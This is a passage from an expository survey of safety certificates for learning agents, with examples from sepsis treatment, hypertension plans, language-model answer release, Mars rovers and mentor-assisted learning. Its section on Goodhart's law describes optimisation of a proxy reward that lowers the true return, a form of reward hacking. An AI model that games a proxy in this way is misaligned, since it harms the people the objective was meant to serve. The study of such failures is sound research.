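The guarantee also covers only one action. If a task requires 20 actions, each with an independent 2.6 percent chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe action is 41 percent. Akewar and Ranjan suggest dividing a total risk budget among the actions, or using methods that stay valid over time.

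A more basic limit is that SafeCommit can't rule out a world that isn't on its list of candidates. If the list omits the true world with probability $\beta$, the bound rises to $\alpha + \beta$. When Akewar and Ranjan removed the true world in about 10 percent of cases, the unsafe rate rose from 2.6 to 10.1 percent, and the agent never fell back, because the remaining worlds all implied the same wrong action and the gate allowed it.

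### Answers under an error limit

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) controls the error rate among the outputs that a system releases. In its example, a hospital runs its own language model to answer clinical questions and keeps training it. The hospital's contract allows at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the released answers to fail an automatic check. If the check can run before release, the hospital could withhold every answer that fails, so a certificate is useful mainly when the result comes after release.

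The method, CSA, asks the model each question five times and uses the agreement among the answers as a measure of confidence. It considers 15 possible confidence thresholds for releasing an answer. For each threshold, it places a separate series of bets against the claim that answers above the threshold fail too often. A correct answer raises the wealth from those bets and a failed one lowers it. CSA certifies the threshold once the wealth is high enough. It releases no answers until it has certified at least one threshold, and then it uses the most permissive one certified.

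Suppose the limit is 20 percent, every answer clears a threshold, and 10 percent of the answers fail. Under CSA's betting rule, a failure multiplies the wealth by about 0.875 and a success by about 1.031. Because 15 sceptics bet at once, each needs about 490 dollars rather than 20 for $\delta = 0.05$. Reaching that amount takes roughly 430 answers, even though the model was well within the limit from the start.

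Khosravi and Huo tested CSA on 480 simulated streams from eight benchmarks in medicine, law, finance, mathematics and science, and it never exceeded the error limit. At the limits they highlight, it released between 29 and 72 percent of the answers, depending on the benchmark. In five further tests, where the language models kept training while they answered, CSA stayed within the limit in all 100 streams and released at least half of the answers.

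The paper's results contradict its claim that CSA combines this safety record with "non-refusing deployment on every cell". In nine of the 16 tests with deliberately unfavourable orderings of the questions, CSA released no answers and therefore had no violations. Six of the nine competing methods released answers in all 16 tests, but each exceeded the limit in at least nine of them.

The theorem is also weaker than the contract. It bounds the failure rate by $\alpha$ plus a margin that shrinks as the number of released answers grows, so a cluster of early failures can break the contract even though the theorem holds. It assumes that more confident answers fail less often and that this relationship doesn't drift too fast. An answer that passes the check but harms a patient in some other way doesn't count as a failure.

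### When a person makes the final choice

A policy certificate covers the whole policy. If the agent recommends a drug at each of ten visits and the doctor overrules it at the third, the certificate no longer applies, even if the doctor's choice is almost as good. Small losses can also add up. For example, ten choices that are each worse by 0.1 points lose one point in total.

Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, certify a *set-valued policy*, which offers a menu of actions in each state. Their guarantee holds however the person chooses from the menus over time, including different choices on different visits to the same state. It also holds for every model $M$ in a set $\mathcal{U}$ of plausible models. The quantity they limit is

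$$\max_{M \in \mathcal{U}}\left(\rho^\star_M - \min_{\pi}\rho_M(\pi)\right)$$

where the minimum runs over all policies that choose only from the menus. Both terms refer to the *same* model, and this makes the guarantee much tighter. Suppose each state has only one possible action, which earns 8 points under one model and 5 under another. The loss is zero under both, because no better choice exists. Subtracting the lowest return from the highest optimum would give 3.

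Checking exactly whether the loss stays within this limit is NP-hard, even if each menu contains a single action. Testing only the extreme models isn't enough, since in one of Song and Marrero's examples the loss is 1.43 at the extremes and 1.63 in between. They therefore compute an upper bound on the loss and add actions to the menus one at a time, as long as the bound stays within the limit.

They applied the method to treatment plans for high blood pressure over ten years. The models differ in their forecasts of a patient's blood pressure and two measures of cholesterol. The limit was 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, or about eleven days in full health. Of the 32.0 million US adults for whom the rules allow more than one treatment at some point, 93.6 percent got a certified plan that offered a choice. The certified plan offered no choice for 0.7 percent, no plan could meet the limit for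 3.4 percent, and the computation was inconclusive for 2.2 percent.

When Song and Marrero built the menus from the central forecast alone, only 0.2 percent of the plans stayed within the limit under all the forecasts. The typical loss among the rest was 0.30 quality-adjusted life-years, ten times the limit. A doctor who offered those menus would have had no warning, because each plan was within the limit under the forecast used to make it.

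Refusals were concentrated among adults with a systolic pressure of 140 to 159 and a low predicted risk of heart attack and stroke. Only 64 percent of them got a certified choice, compared with 97 percent of adults with the same pressure and a higher risk. Low-risk forecasts can favour few drugs and high-risk forecasts many, and sometimes no single plan is good enough under both.

This certificate is true if the patient's real model is in the set and guarantees nothing otherwise, so it has no failure probability. The main analysis treats the effects of the drugs as known, so an error in those effects would put the real model outside the set. In a sample of 244 patients, at least 234 had a certified choice with the original forecast ranges, but the method could confirm one for only 155 when the ranges were twice as wide.

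### How the gates compare

| Gate | What it bounds | Main assumptions | Refusals in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy certificate (Dann and colleagues) | Return and shortfall in the next episode | The model has the right form | No test with interventions |
| Gated deployment (Karampatziakis and colleagues) | Difference from the incumbent | The incumbent chooses at random with known probabilities | Waited for 657 images |
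| IAPO (Liu and Xiong) | Gain over the current policy | Later tasks resemble the validation tasks | No harmful update passed in 6,000 runs |
| InvEvolve (Huang and colleagues) | Saving compared with a reference rule | Past demand is a guide to future demand | Reference rule runs if nothing passes |
| SafeCommit (Akewar and Ranjan) | Chance of an unsafe action | The list of worlds includes the true one | 52.8% without probes, 2.4% with one |
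| CSA (Khosravi and Huo) | Failure rate among released answers | Confidence predicts failure, with little drift | 28–71% of answers; all answers in 9 of 16 hard tests |
| Set-valued policy (Song and Marrero) | Loss under any choice from the menus | The set of models includes the true one | No plan for 3.4% of patients, 2.2% undecided |

Only the policy certificate and the set-valued policy compare a policy with the best one available. The gates that compare a policy with an incumbent need far less evidence, because they can ignore every option that neither policy uses. SafeCommit and CSA don't measure performance against another policy, so an agent could satisfy either one while doing its job badly, as long as its actions are safe or its released answers pass the check.

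The consequences of a refusal also differ. When gated deployment holds back a candidate policy, patients get the same treatment as before. When SafeCommit falls back, the task stays undone until someone else does it, and when CSA withholds an answer, a clinician has to find it. A hospital could accept a gate that rejects nine out of ten proposed policies, but an assistant that answers one question in ten would save its staff little work.

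## When a certificate is wrong

A failure probability $\delta$ of 5 percent covers only the chance of unlucky data. The proof behind a certificate also assumes, for example, that the model has the right form or that the illness stays the same, and $\delta$ doesn't include the chance that such an assumption is false. If one is false, every certificate in the run may be wrong, and more data can make the certificates smaller while they remain wrong.

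### The wrong kind of model

Suppose a drug cures 80 percent of patients aged 50, and the cure rate falls steadily to 20 percent at ages 20 and 80. An agent assumes that the cure rate follows a straight line in age, the kind of assumption that ORLC-SI makes. It has given the drug to 10,000 patients, spread evenly between ages 20 and 80. The best-fitting line is flat at 50 percent, and the usual margin of error for an 80-year-old is about 3 points. So the agent reports that the drug cures between 47 and 53 percent of 80-year-olds, when it cures only 20 percent of them.

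Suppose a second drug cures 40 percent of patients at every age. The agent still gives 80-year-olds the first drug, with a certificate of 6 points, although the true gap is 20 points. After a million patients, the certificate falls to about 0.6 points, but the gap is still 20.

*Frozen Policy Iteration* includes this kind of error in its theorem. The algorithm assumes that, under any policy, the value of each action is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, give or take an error of at most $\kappa$. Its bound on the number of bad episodes then holds only for tolerances

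$$\epsilon > C\sqrt{d}\,H\kappa$$

where $C$ is a constant. More data can't lower this floor. Suppose the algorithm collects data until its statistical uncertainty about an action falls to $b$, which takes about $d/b^2$ observations, ignoring logarithms. In a least-squares fit, errors of size $\kappa$ in $n$ observations can shift the prediction by up to $\sqrt{n}\,\kappa b$, which comes to

$$\sqrt{d/b^2}\;\kappa\, b = \sqrt{d}\,\kappa$$

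The $b$ cancels because a smaller $b$ requires more observations, and their errors add up to the same total. The factor $H$ appears because the agent can make a mistake of this size at every step.

With 25 features, ten visits and $\kappa = 0.02$, the floor is one point times $C$. A medical model with an error of 0.02 on a ten-point scale would be a very good fit. The regret bound is worse because it includes a permanent loss of order $\sqrt{d}H^2\kappa$ per episode, which is 10 points with the same numbers, the most a patient can lose. These floors come from one algorithm's guarantees, so another method might do better. A user who knew $\kappa$ could add the floor to each certificate, but $\kappa$ is usually unknown.

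Neural networks make the problem harder to see. Steier warns that applying linear bounds to the features of an arbitrary deep network can produce misleading confidence, because the true values may not be linear in those features. A common substitute is an *ensemble*, several networks trained from different random starting points, whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. This disagreement can be a useful warning, but it isn't a valid bound. If five agents each fit a straight line to a random half of the 10,000 patients, all five lines are nearly flat. Their predictions for 80-year-olds agree to within a few points, and all are wrong by about 30 points.

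More flexible models would fit the curve in this example, but they can still share an error from the data. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) evaluates each policy with three models trained on the same hospital records with different random seeds. Disagreement among the models can reveal unstable training, but if the records omit something the doctors knew, the three estimates can all be wrong in the same direction.

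### When the illness changes

If the agent observes the relevant features and its model is right, a shift in the mix of patients only makes the certificates grow, as in Dann and colleagues' simulation. A change in the drugs' effects is more dangerous because the patients look the same as before.

Suppose an antibiotic has cured 60 percent of 10,000 patients when the bacteria become resistant and the cure rate drops to 30 percent. After 1,000 more patients, the agent's average is still 57 percent. The confidence sequence from the section on stopping has a margin of 2 points at this stage, so the agent reports 55 to 59 percent. The interval is narrow because the agent has so much data, but most of that data was collected before the bacteria became resistant.

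The agent could forget old patients and use only the last 500. Its estimate would then recover fully within 500 patients of the change, but its margin could never fall below about 6 points, even if the illness stayed the same for years. A user who knows that the cure rate drifts by at most $v$ per patient can choose the size of this window, $W$, more carefully. The average over the window differs from the current rate by at most about $vW/2$, so for a single look at the data the total margin is

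$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2W}} + \frac{vW}{2}$$

If the rate can drift by one percentage point per 100 patients, the best window is about 570 patients and the margin is about 8.5 points. More patients cannot reduce the margin below that. The guarantee also requires the drift to stay within $v$, and a sudden mutation can change the rate faster than any limit that seemed reasonable beforehand.

### Records that leave options out

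An agent that learns from a fixed set of records can't explore to fill in what is missing. The standard approach is *pessimism*, which means choosing the policy with the highest lower bound instead of the highest upper bound. Let $L(\pi)$ be a lower bound on the return of policy $\pi$, equal to its estimated return minus a margin $b(\pi)$. If all the margins are valid at once and the agent chooses $\hat\pi$, then for any other policy $\pi$

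$$\rho(\hat\pi) \ge L(\hat\pi) \ge L(\pi) \ge \rho(\pi) - 2b(\pi)$$

So the chosen policy is nearly as good as every policy that the records cover well, and $L(\hat\pi)$ is a valid lower bound on its return. But the inequality is useful for comparing it with the *best* policy only if the records cover that policy, and the user doesn't know whether they do.

Suppose the doctors prescribed drugs A and B but never drug C. Drug A cured 60 percent of patients, with a margin of 2 points, and drug B cured 70 percent, with a margin of 3. The pessimistic agent picks B and correctly reports a cure rate of at least 67 percent. Since C might cure everyone, the optimality certificate has to be 33 points. More records from the same doctors can lower it only to 30, unless an assumption links C to the other drugs.

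Theorists measure this problem with a *concentrability coefficient*, roughly the largest ratio between how often the best policy would take an action in some state and how often the records contain it. If the best policy would give a drug to half of all patients in some condition, and the doctors gave it to one in 200 of them, the ratio is 100. According to Steier, an agent needs more data when the coefficient is large, however simple the problem is otherwise. If the coefficient is infinite, the agent can't reliably improve its policy without further assumptions. A theorem that requires a finite coefficient therefore applies only if the doctors have already tried what the best policy would do.

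Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, show what can happen without enough pessimism. They trained policies on records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so the algorithm estimated that minimal treatment, which doctors had hardly ever tried on them, might work better.

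### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to improve sepsis treatment in this way used confidence bounds both to choose a policy and to judge it. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) describes a policy that every four hours picks one of five doses of intravenous fluid and one of five doses of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers trained it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston. They grouped the patients' measurements into 750 states and set the reward at +100 for survival and −100 for death. To keep the policy close to existing practice, they excluded treatments that the doctors had rarely used.

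The researchers trained 500 versions of the policy, each on a random 80 percent of the data. They estimated each version's value on the remaining patients by importance weighting, then resampled those patients to see how much the estimate varied. They kept the version whose value had the highest 95 percent lower bound. This bound was above the 95 percent upper bound for the doctors' policy. On 79,073 admissions to other hospitals, the AI policy had a median estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors.

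Choosing the highest of 500 lower bounds favours those that are too high by chance. The test on other hospitals corrects for this, but it uses the same weighting method and the same kinds of measurements, so it can repeat any error they cause. The size of the result also calls for caution. With these rewards, a value of 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of about 8 percent, or less once the study's small discount for later rewards is included, whereas 16.4 percent of patients in the test hospitals died.

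Such an estimate can go wrong because of how it weights patients. To avoid weights of exactly zero, the researchers evaluated a softened policy that follows the recommendation 99 percent of the time and spreads the other 1 percent over 24 alternatives. Even so, if a doctor departs from the recommendation once, the patient's weight is about 2,400 times smaller than if the doctor had followed it, assuming the doctor was equally likely to choose either treatment. The estimate therefore depends mostly on patients whose doctors happened to agree with the policy throughout.

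Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's authors, had measured this effect a few months earlier on the same Boston database, using a similar but unsoftened policy. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had a weight above zero. These patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Under one of the estimators, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored highest, because only patients who needed neither count towards its value.

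The AI Clinician paper also reports that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues had found that this pattern is weak evidence for a policy. They plotted mortality against the difference between actual and recommended doses for a policy that chooses doses at random and for one that never treats, and got similar curves. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so mortality is high among patients whose doses are far from almost any modest recommendation.

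In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that in the original paper's results, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' policy. They also trained a similar policy on 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. Its estimated value was well above the doctors', yet for one patient it recommended no treatment during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

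The original team replied in 2019 in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician*. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues objected, fairly, that the critics had used a different model and a different group of patients, and had picked out a single case. They also argued that the estimate for the no-drug policy covers only the healthiest patients, but this confirms that the estimator can rank a harmful policy above the doctors. Their own policy, by contrast, gives more vasopressors than the doctors did, and in 513 of the 750 states more than 5 percent of the treatments in the training data matched its recommendation. The reply doesn't show that the patients who determine the AI policy's value are typical. The team agreed that the system was nowhere near ready for clinical use and needed prospective testing.

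### What the records don't contain

The faults in the weighting would exist even if the records were complete. *Hidden confounding* arises when something affects both the doctor's choice and the outcome but is missing from the data. Suppose half of the patients in one recorded state are severely ill, which the doctors can see at the bedside but the database doesn't show:

| | Share given the drug | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
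|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| Mildly ill | 10% | 95% | 90% |
| All, as recorded | 50% | 63.5% | 86% |

The drug helps both groups, but in the records 86 percent of untreated patients survive and only 63.5 percent of treated patients do. An agent with enough of this data would certify that never giving the drug is optimal, although that policy saves 70 percent of patients and giving everyone the drug saves 77.5 percent. More records would not correct the error, because they would only narrow the intervals around the two recorded survival rates.

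*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) identifies a real confounder of this type. Doctors often stop vasopressors because a dying patient has moved to comfort care, and the records have no label that separates this from stopping because the patient has improved. Because of this problem, the AI Clinician study excluded patients whose vasopressors had stopped by the end of the recorded period and who died within the next 24 hours. This rule catches the clearest cases but can miss a patient who lived for two more days.

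Simulators show the effect directly because the true outcome of every policy is known. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag in which off-policy evaluation gave overly optimistic results when the learner couldn't see the patients' glucose levels or whether they had diabetes.

With real records, researchers can only look for signs of error. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) applied a standard check from medical statistics to the sepsis data. If the weights are right, patients who received different treatments should have the same average age, blood pressure and so on after weighting. The differences were larger than the usual limit. On test data, weighting made the groups more similar only for about the first two four-hour periods, and afterwards it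 made them less similar.

Spear and colleagues conclude that either the records are confounded, or the model of the doctors' choices is wrong, or the check is too noisy for long treatments. With 25 options per period, there are 15,625 possible sequences after three periods, so very few patients share one. Capping and rescaling the weights, two common ways to reduce the noise, appeared to restore the balance, but in long treatments they make the weights nearly equal, so the check in effect compares the unweighted patients. Even a good result wouldn't have ruled out hidden confounding, because the check covers only what the database contains. Gottesman and colleagues note that no statistical test can establish that the data include every confounder.

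One remedy is to assume a limit on how strongly a hidden factor can affect the doctors' choices and compute the worst case within that limit. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) applies this approach to the sepsis records. In the table above, severe illness raises the odds of getting the drug from 1:1 to 9:1, so a bound that allows only for a factor of 2 could still be false. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead uses other measurements as indirect evidence about the hidden factor, but these must be related to it in the right way.

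Researchers still judge policies by intervals that ignore hidden confounding. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, the 95 percent interval is 1.91 to 1.96 for a learned steroid policy and 1.82 to 1.87 for the doctors' policy. The gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance, but it provides no evidence about hidden confounding.

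### The wrong reward

So far we have assumed that the reward is the right one. Suppose instead that the clinic scores each visit by the patient's symptoms, and one drug relieves symptoms but slowly damages the kidneys. A policy that relies on this drug earns 8.9 points when the best possible score is 9.0, so a certificate of 0.1 is correct. If the score included kidney damage, the same policy might earn only 5 points while another earned 8.

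The symptom score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the clinic wants. If the proxy return and the true return differ by at most $m$ for every policy, a proxy certificate of $\epsilon$ implies a true gap of at most $\epsilon + 2m$. More data reduces $\epsilon$ but not $m$.

Optimising a proxy often improves the true objective at first and then makes it worse, which is a form of *Goodhart's law*. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues measured how often this happens in small simulated problems such as grids and trees. They drew a true reward and a proxy at random, then optimised the proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true return ended below its peak.

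Their explanation is geometric. Let $\eta^\pi$ be the list of how often policy $\pi$ takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards, so a reward function acts as a direction in the space of possible lists, and a policy earns more by moving further in that direction. Two reward functions are similar if the angle between their directions is small. (Karwowski and colleagues first remove the part of each reward that no policy can influence.)

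At first, optimisation can move straight along the proxy's direction, and the true return rises too if the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees away. But frequencies can't be negative and must fit the dynamics, so the policy eventually reaches a boundary and has to continue along it. The new direction may be more than 90 degrees from the true reward's, and then every further step along it lowers the true return.

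This leads to a stopping rule. Suppose the true reward is within a known angle $\theta$ of the proxy $R_1$, and the optimiser wants to move from policy $A$ to policy $B$. Karwowski and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that some true reward within this angle makes $A$ better than $B$ exactly when

$$\frac{\rho_1(B)-\rho_1(A)}{\lVert \eta^B-\eta^A\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1\rVert$$

where $\rho_1$ is the return under the proxy. The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of change in behaviour. If the step makes an angle $\phi$ with the proxy, this equals $\lVert R_1\rVert\cos\phi$. The least favourable true reward lies on the far side of the proxy, at an angle of $\phi+\theta$ from the step. The step harms it if $\phi+\theta$ exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as $\cos\phi < \sin\theta$.

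So the optimiser should stop before the first step that satisfies the inequality. For $\theta = 30$ degrees, this is the first step that gains less than half as much per unit of change as a step straight along the proxy. If the gains per unit only ever decrease, the policy at that point has the best worst-case true return of any along the path. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round and would continue exactly when the theorem requires stopping.)

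This rule can conflict with a stopping rule based on certificates. An agent that waits for a small certificate on the symptom score must get close to the best possible score, but Karwowski and colleagues' rule may stop it while its policy's proxy gap is still large. A user who insists on a small certificate would then reject the safer policy.

In the experiments, stopping early always prevented the fall in true return, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem. This is because the rule stops as soon as the return would fall under *any* possible true reward. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. If the true angle is larger than the $\theta$ that the user supplies, the protection can fail completely. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward,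 but the estimate then needs a safety margin.

### Catching a false certificate

The easiest check uses data the agent already has. If every return certificate is valid, the average reward over a series of patients should lie between the certificates' average lower and upper bounds, within a margin for chance. In the example of the resistant bacteria, the agent claims a cure rate of at least 55 percent when only 30 percent recover. A check that started when the change happened would need about 30 patients to expose this. Since nobody knows when a change will come, a real check has to consider many starting points and takes somewhat longer.

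This check can't test the optimality certificate, because the agent doesn't observe the best possible return. *Regret balancing* gets some evidence about the certificate by running several learners with different assumptions. Each learner has a claimed limit on its total shortfall, such as the sum of its certificates. The next patient goes to the learner with the smallest claimed limit so far, so learners with tighter limits get more patients.

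Suppose learner $i$ has treated $n_i$ patients, earned a total reward of $U_i$ and claimed a total shortfall of at most $B_i$. If its claim is true, no policy can earn more on average than $(U_i+B_i)/n_i$ plus a margin $m_i$. The rewards of another learner $j$ show what is achievable. So if

$$\frac{U_i+B_i}{n_i} + m_i < \frac{U_j}{n_j} - m_j$$

then learner $i$'s claim is false, and the method drops it. Suppose two learners have treated 2,000 of the clinic's patients each. The first has averaged 5.0 points and claims an average shortfall of at most 0.3. The second has averaged 6.5. With a margin of 0.46 for each, the first learner's claim implies that no policy earns more than 5.76, but the second has shown that at least 6.04 is possible.

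The test can only find a contradiction if some learner exceeds another's claimed limit. If every learner avoids drug C, all their claims may be false without the test detecting it. The learners must also treat similar patients, because one that happens to get healthier patients will appear to refute the others' claims.

Averages can also hide a large error in a small group. In the straight-line example, the misguided agent gives everyone the first drug and cures 50 percent, while the best policy cures 53 percent. Regret balancing can't detect the difference until the margins and the claimed shortfall add up to less than 3 points, which takes on the order of 100,000 patients per learner. Until then, each 80-year-old the agent treats has a 20-point lower chance of a cure than under the best policy.

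A *residual test* can find this error much sooner. For an action $a$ in state $s$, the Bellman residual is

$$r + V(s') - Q(s,a)$$

where $r$ is the observed reward, $s'$ is the next state, $Q$ is the model's value for the action and $V$ is its value for the next state. If the model is right, the residual averages zero for every kind of patient. Steier recommends fitting the values to data from a random policy and then computing the residuals on data that the fit didn't use. If they grow with the horizon, the linear model is probably wrong, and the user should try richer features.

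For the straight line, the average residual over all ages is zero, so a test of the overall average would pass the model. Among 80-year-olds the average is −30 percentage points, which is large enough to detect with a few dozen patients. The user therefore has to test the right groups. Squaring the residuals keeps them from cancelling out, but the squares also include random variation, so a large value doesn't prove that the model is wrong. Data from a random policy may also contain few of the states that a good policy reaches after many steps.

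A residual test on held-out records can't detect hidden confounding either. In the example with hidden severity, new records from the same doctors would again show 63.5 percent survival with the drug and 86 percent without, so the model would fit them perfectly. Assigning the drug at random to new patients would reveal the true rates of 77.5 percent with the drug and 70 percent without, but it would mean withholding the drug from some of them. A randomised trial that measures only symptoms still can't correct the wrong reward, so the clinic would also have to test the patients' kidneys.

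## What certified performance does for safety

Dann and colleagues argue that certificates can make learning agents safer for patients. An agent's performance is uneven while it learns, and regret and PAC bounds don't show which episodes are bad. A valid warning before an episode lets a person step in, which reduces harm to patients provided that the warning is tight and the person acts on it.

Optimistic agents switch to worse policies without notice, and a bound on total loss can't reveal when. Whether a warning reduces harm depends on how many alarms are false and how well the person who takes over performs. Suppose an agent's policy falls 3 points short for 50 of 1,000 patients and is optimal for everyone else, a total loss of 150 points. A valid certificate with an alarm threshold below 3 points flags all 50. Suppose it also flags 70 others, so that the share of alarms that are false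 is about the same as in Dann and colleagues' simulation. If a doctor treats all 120 and falls 1 point short of the best policy each time, the loss is 120 points, so the alarm prevents a fifth of the harm. With no false alarms, it would prevent two thirds. If the doctor falls 1.25 points short with the 70 false alarms, it prevents none.

### What people do with the number

The doctor may also ignore the alarm. If they dismiss half of the 120 alarms at random, the loss is 135 points, and half of the benefit is gone.

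Nobody intervened in Dann and colleagues' simulations, and in practice a doctor might not take over in the right cases. A doctor could easily mistake a certificate of 2.9 for a forecast and expect to lose 2.9 points when the true gap is zero. Almost every certificate is also large early in learning, so a doctor may see hundreds of alarms, most followed by good outcomes, and stop reading them before a useful one appears.

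In the example, the policy falls 1.25 points short on average for the flagged patients, so the doctor should take over only if they would fall short by less. Even a careful reader of the certificate doesn't know this average, because the gaps are hidden from the agent and it can't report it. A clinic could find out whether the doctor does better by letting the agent treat a random half of the flagged patients and comparing the outcomes with the doctor's, but this exposes some patients to the policies that the alarm is meant to stop. A safer experiment would give doctors simulated patients and show the certificate for half of them. The experimenters would know the true gaps and could measure whether seeing the certificate leads doctors to step in more often when the policy is poor.

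### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Certifying that a policy is close to the best one requires evidence about the alternatives, and trying them may be the most dangerous thing the agent does. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with a choice called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. No learning algorithm can guarantee a good result, because the agent finds out only by making a choice it can't reverse.

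ORLC avoids this problem by assuming that every episode starts afresh. If a patient dies, the agent can do better with the next one, who arrives in the same starting state, but the death is still irreversible.

Without such resets, an agent can be certified optimal even after a disastrous mistake. Some regret bounds compare the agent only with the best possible performance from the states it reaches. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell counts as successful by this standard, since every action there is equally bad. The guarantee of the early algorithm E3 also concerns the agent's current state, so after an irreversible disaster E3 could correctly report that its policy is optimal.

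Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, cite a general version of the conflict, in which an agent can be sure of eventually learning an optimal policy in any environment only if it at some point tries every finite sequence of actions, even those that destroy it. A safe agent therefore has to give up part of that goal or get its evidence from somewhere else.

### Settling for a minimum

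The simplest solution is to certify only a minimum return. The agent then has no reason to test drug C, which nobody has tried.

Somebody still has to collect evidence about the policy itself, and the first patients treated under it have no guarantee. The clinic can reduce this risk by starting from an established treatment, or by using records in which doctors sometimes made the same choices as the policy. It will never learn how much better another policy might have been, but that is probably a worthwhile tradeoff when the standard treatment is good and the alternatives are dangerous.

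### The best policy within a safe set

An agent can explore more than this if it can tell in advance which steps are safe. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) consider a rover on Mars that has to collect samples without driving onto a steep slope. Each place $s$ has an unknown safety value $g(s)$, and the rover must never enter a place where this value is below a threshold $h$. The rover takes noisy measurements of $g$ where it stands and averages those within a radius $\lambda$ to get a lower bound $l(s)$ on the safety of each place near its path.

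The algorithm assumes that $g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. A new place $s$ is therefore safe if some place $s'$ that the rover has already certified satisfies

$$l(s') - L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert \ge h$$

If $L = 0.08$ and the lower bound at a location is 0.12 above the threshold, everything within 1.5 grid cells of that location is safe. The rover adds a place to its safe set only if it can also get there and back over safe ground, because otherwise it could get stuck there. It then explores the edge of the set, where new measurements are most likely to extend it.

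With probability at least $1-\delta$, the rover never enters an unsafe place, even while it is learning. After exploration ends, its policy is within

$$\epsilon = \frac{2\bar\beta}{1-\gamma}$$

of the best policy *that stays in the safe space*. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\bar\beta$ is the margin of error at which the user lets exploration stop. A rich site beyond a steep ridge doesn't count, however good it is, so the agent never has to cross the ridge to rule it out.

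The guarantee on performance is much weaker than the one on safety. The margin $\bar\beta$ has to exceed $L\lambda$, because measurements from one place can be slightly wrong for its neighbours, and more data doesn't remove that error. With the settings from the experiments ($L = 0.08$, $\lambda = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$), the allowed shortfall $\epsilon$ is above 16. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn a discounted total of more than 100, so the theorem allows a shortfall of more than 16 percent of the maximum.

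Murali and colleagues tested the algorithm on real terrain data from a Martian crater region and counted slopes above 29 degrees as unsafe. About a sixth of the 1,600 grid cells were unsafe. The simulated rover entered none of them when it used the algorithm, but entered one during exploration when it used an earlier method.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows where each action leads, starts in a safe place, and has a correct value for $L$. In medicine, the assumption of gradual change is plausible for some dangers and false for others. Blood pressure usually falls further as the dose of a drug rises, so a doctor can increase the dose slowly and stop in time. An allergic reaction may give no warning at a lower dose.

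### Asking for help

If an agent can't tell safe actions from dangerous ones using anything it can measure, it can ask someone who knows. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the agent query a *mentor*, who shows what they would do in the current situation, so the agent learns about a dangerous action without trying it.

Let $\mu_t$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, if none has happened before. The chance of getting through all $T$ steps is then the product

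$$\mu_1 \times \mu_2 \times \dots \times \mu_T$$

and the agent should do nearly as well by this measure as the mentor. This is much stricter than low regret. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions with an average risk of 1 percent each. An average of $1/\sqrt T$ is as good as the best regret bounds promise, but the chance of surviving 10,000 such risks is practically zero. What has to shrink is the *total* risk.

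Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks a mentor for help in a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. They divide the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help in the others. For example, an agent that makes a million decisions across 30,000 sections and asks 1,000 questions has to guess in nearly all sections, and it is wrong half of the time. If a wrong action carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 60,000, and 1 in 120,000 on average, the agent has only about a 2 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

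The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough for an ordinary online learner. (Formally, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension and situations that aren't too concentrated.) The agent runs such a learner on the mentor's answers. Before it follows the learner's suggestion, it looks for the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor took the same action. If that situation is further away than a distance $r$, the agent asks the mentor.

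This works under an assumption called *local generalisation*, which states that copying the mentor's action from a situation at distance $r$ adds a risk of at most $Lr$. The learner limits the number of wrong actions, and the distance check limits the risk of each:

$$\text{total added risk} \le L\, r \times (\text{number of wrong actions})$$

The agent can bring both the total added risk and its rate of asking towards zero by choosing a smaller $r$ for longer runs.

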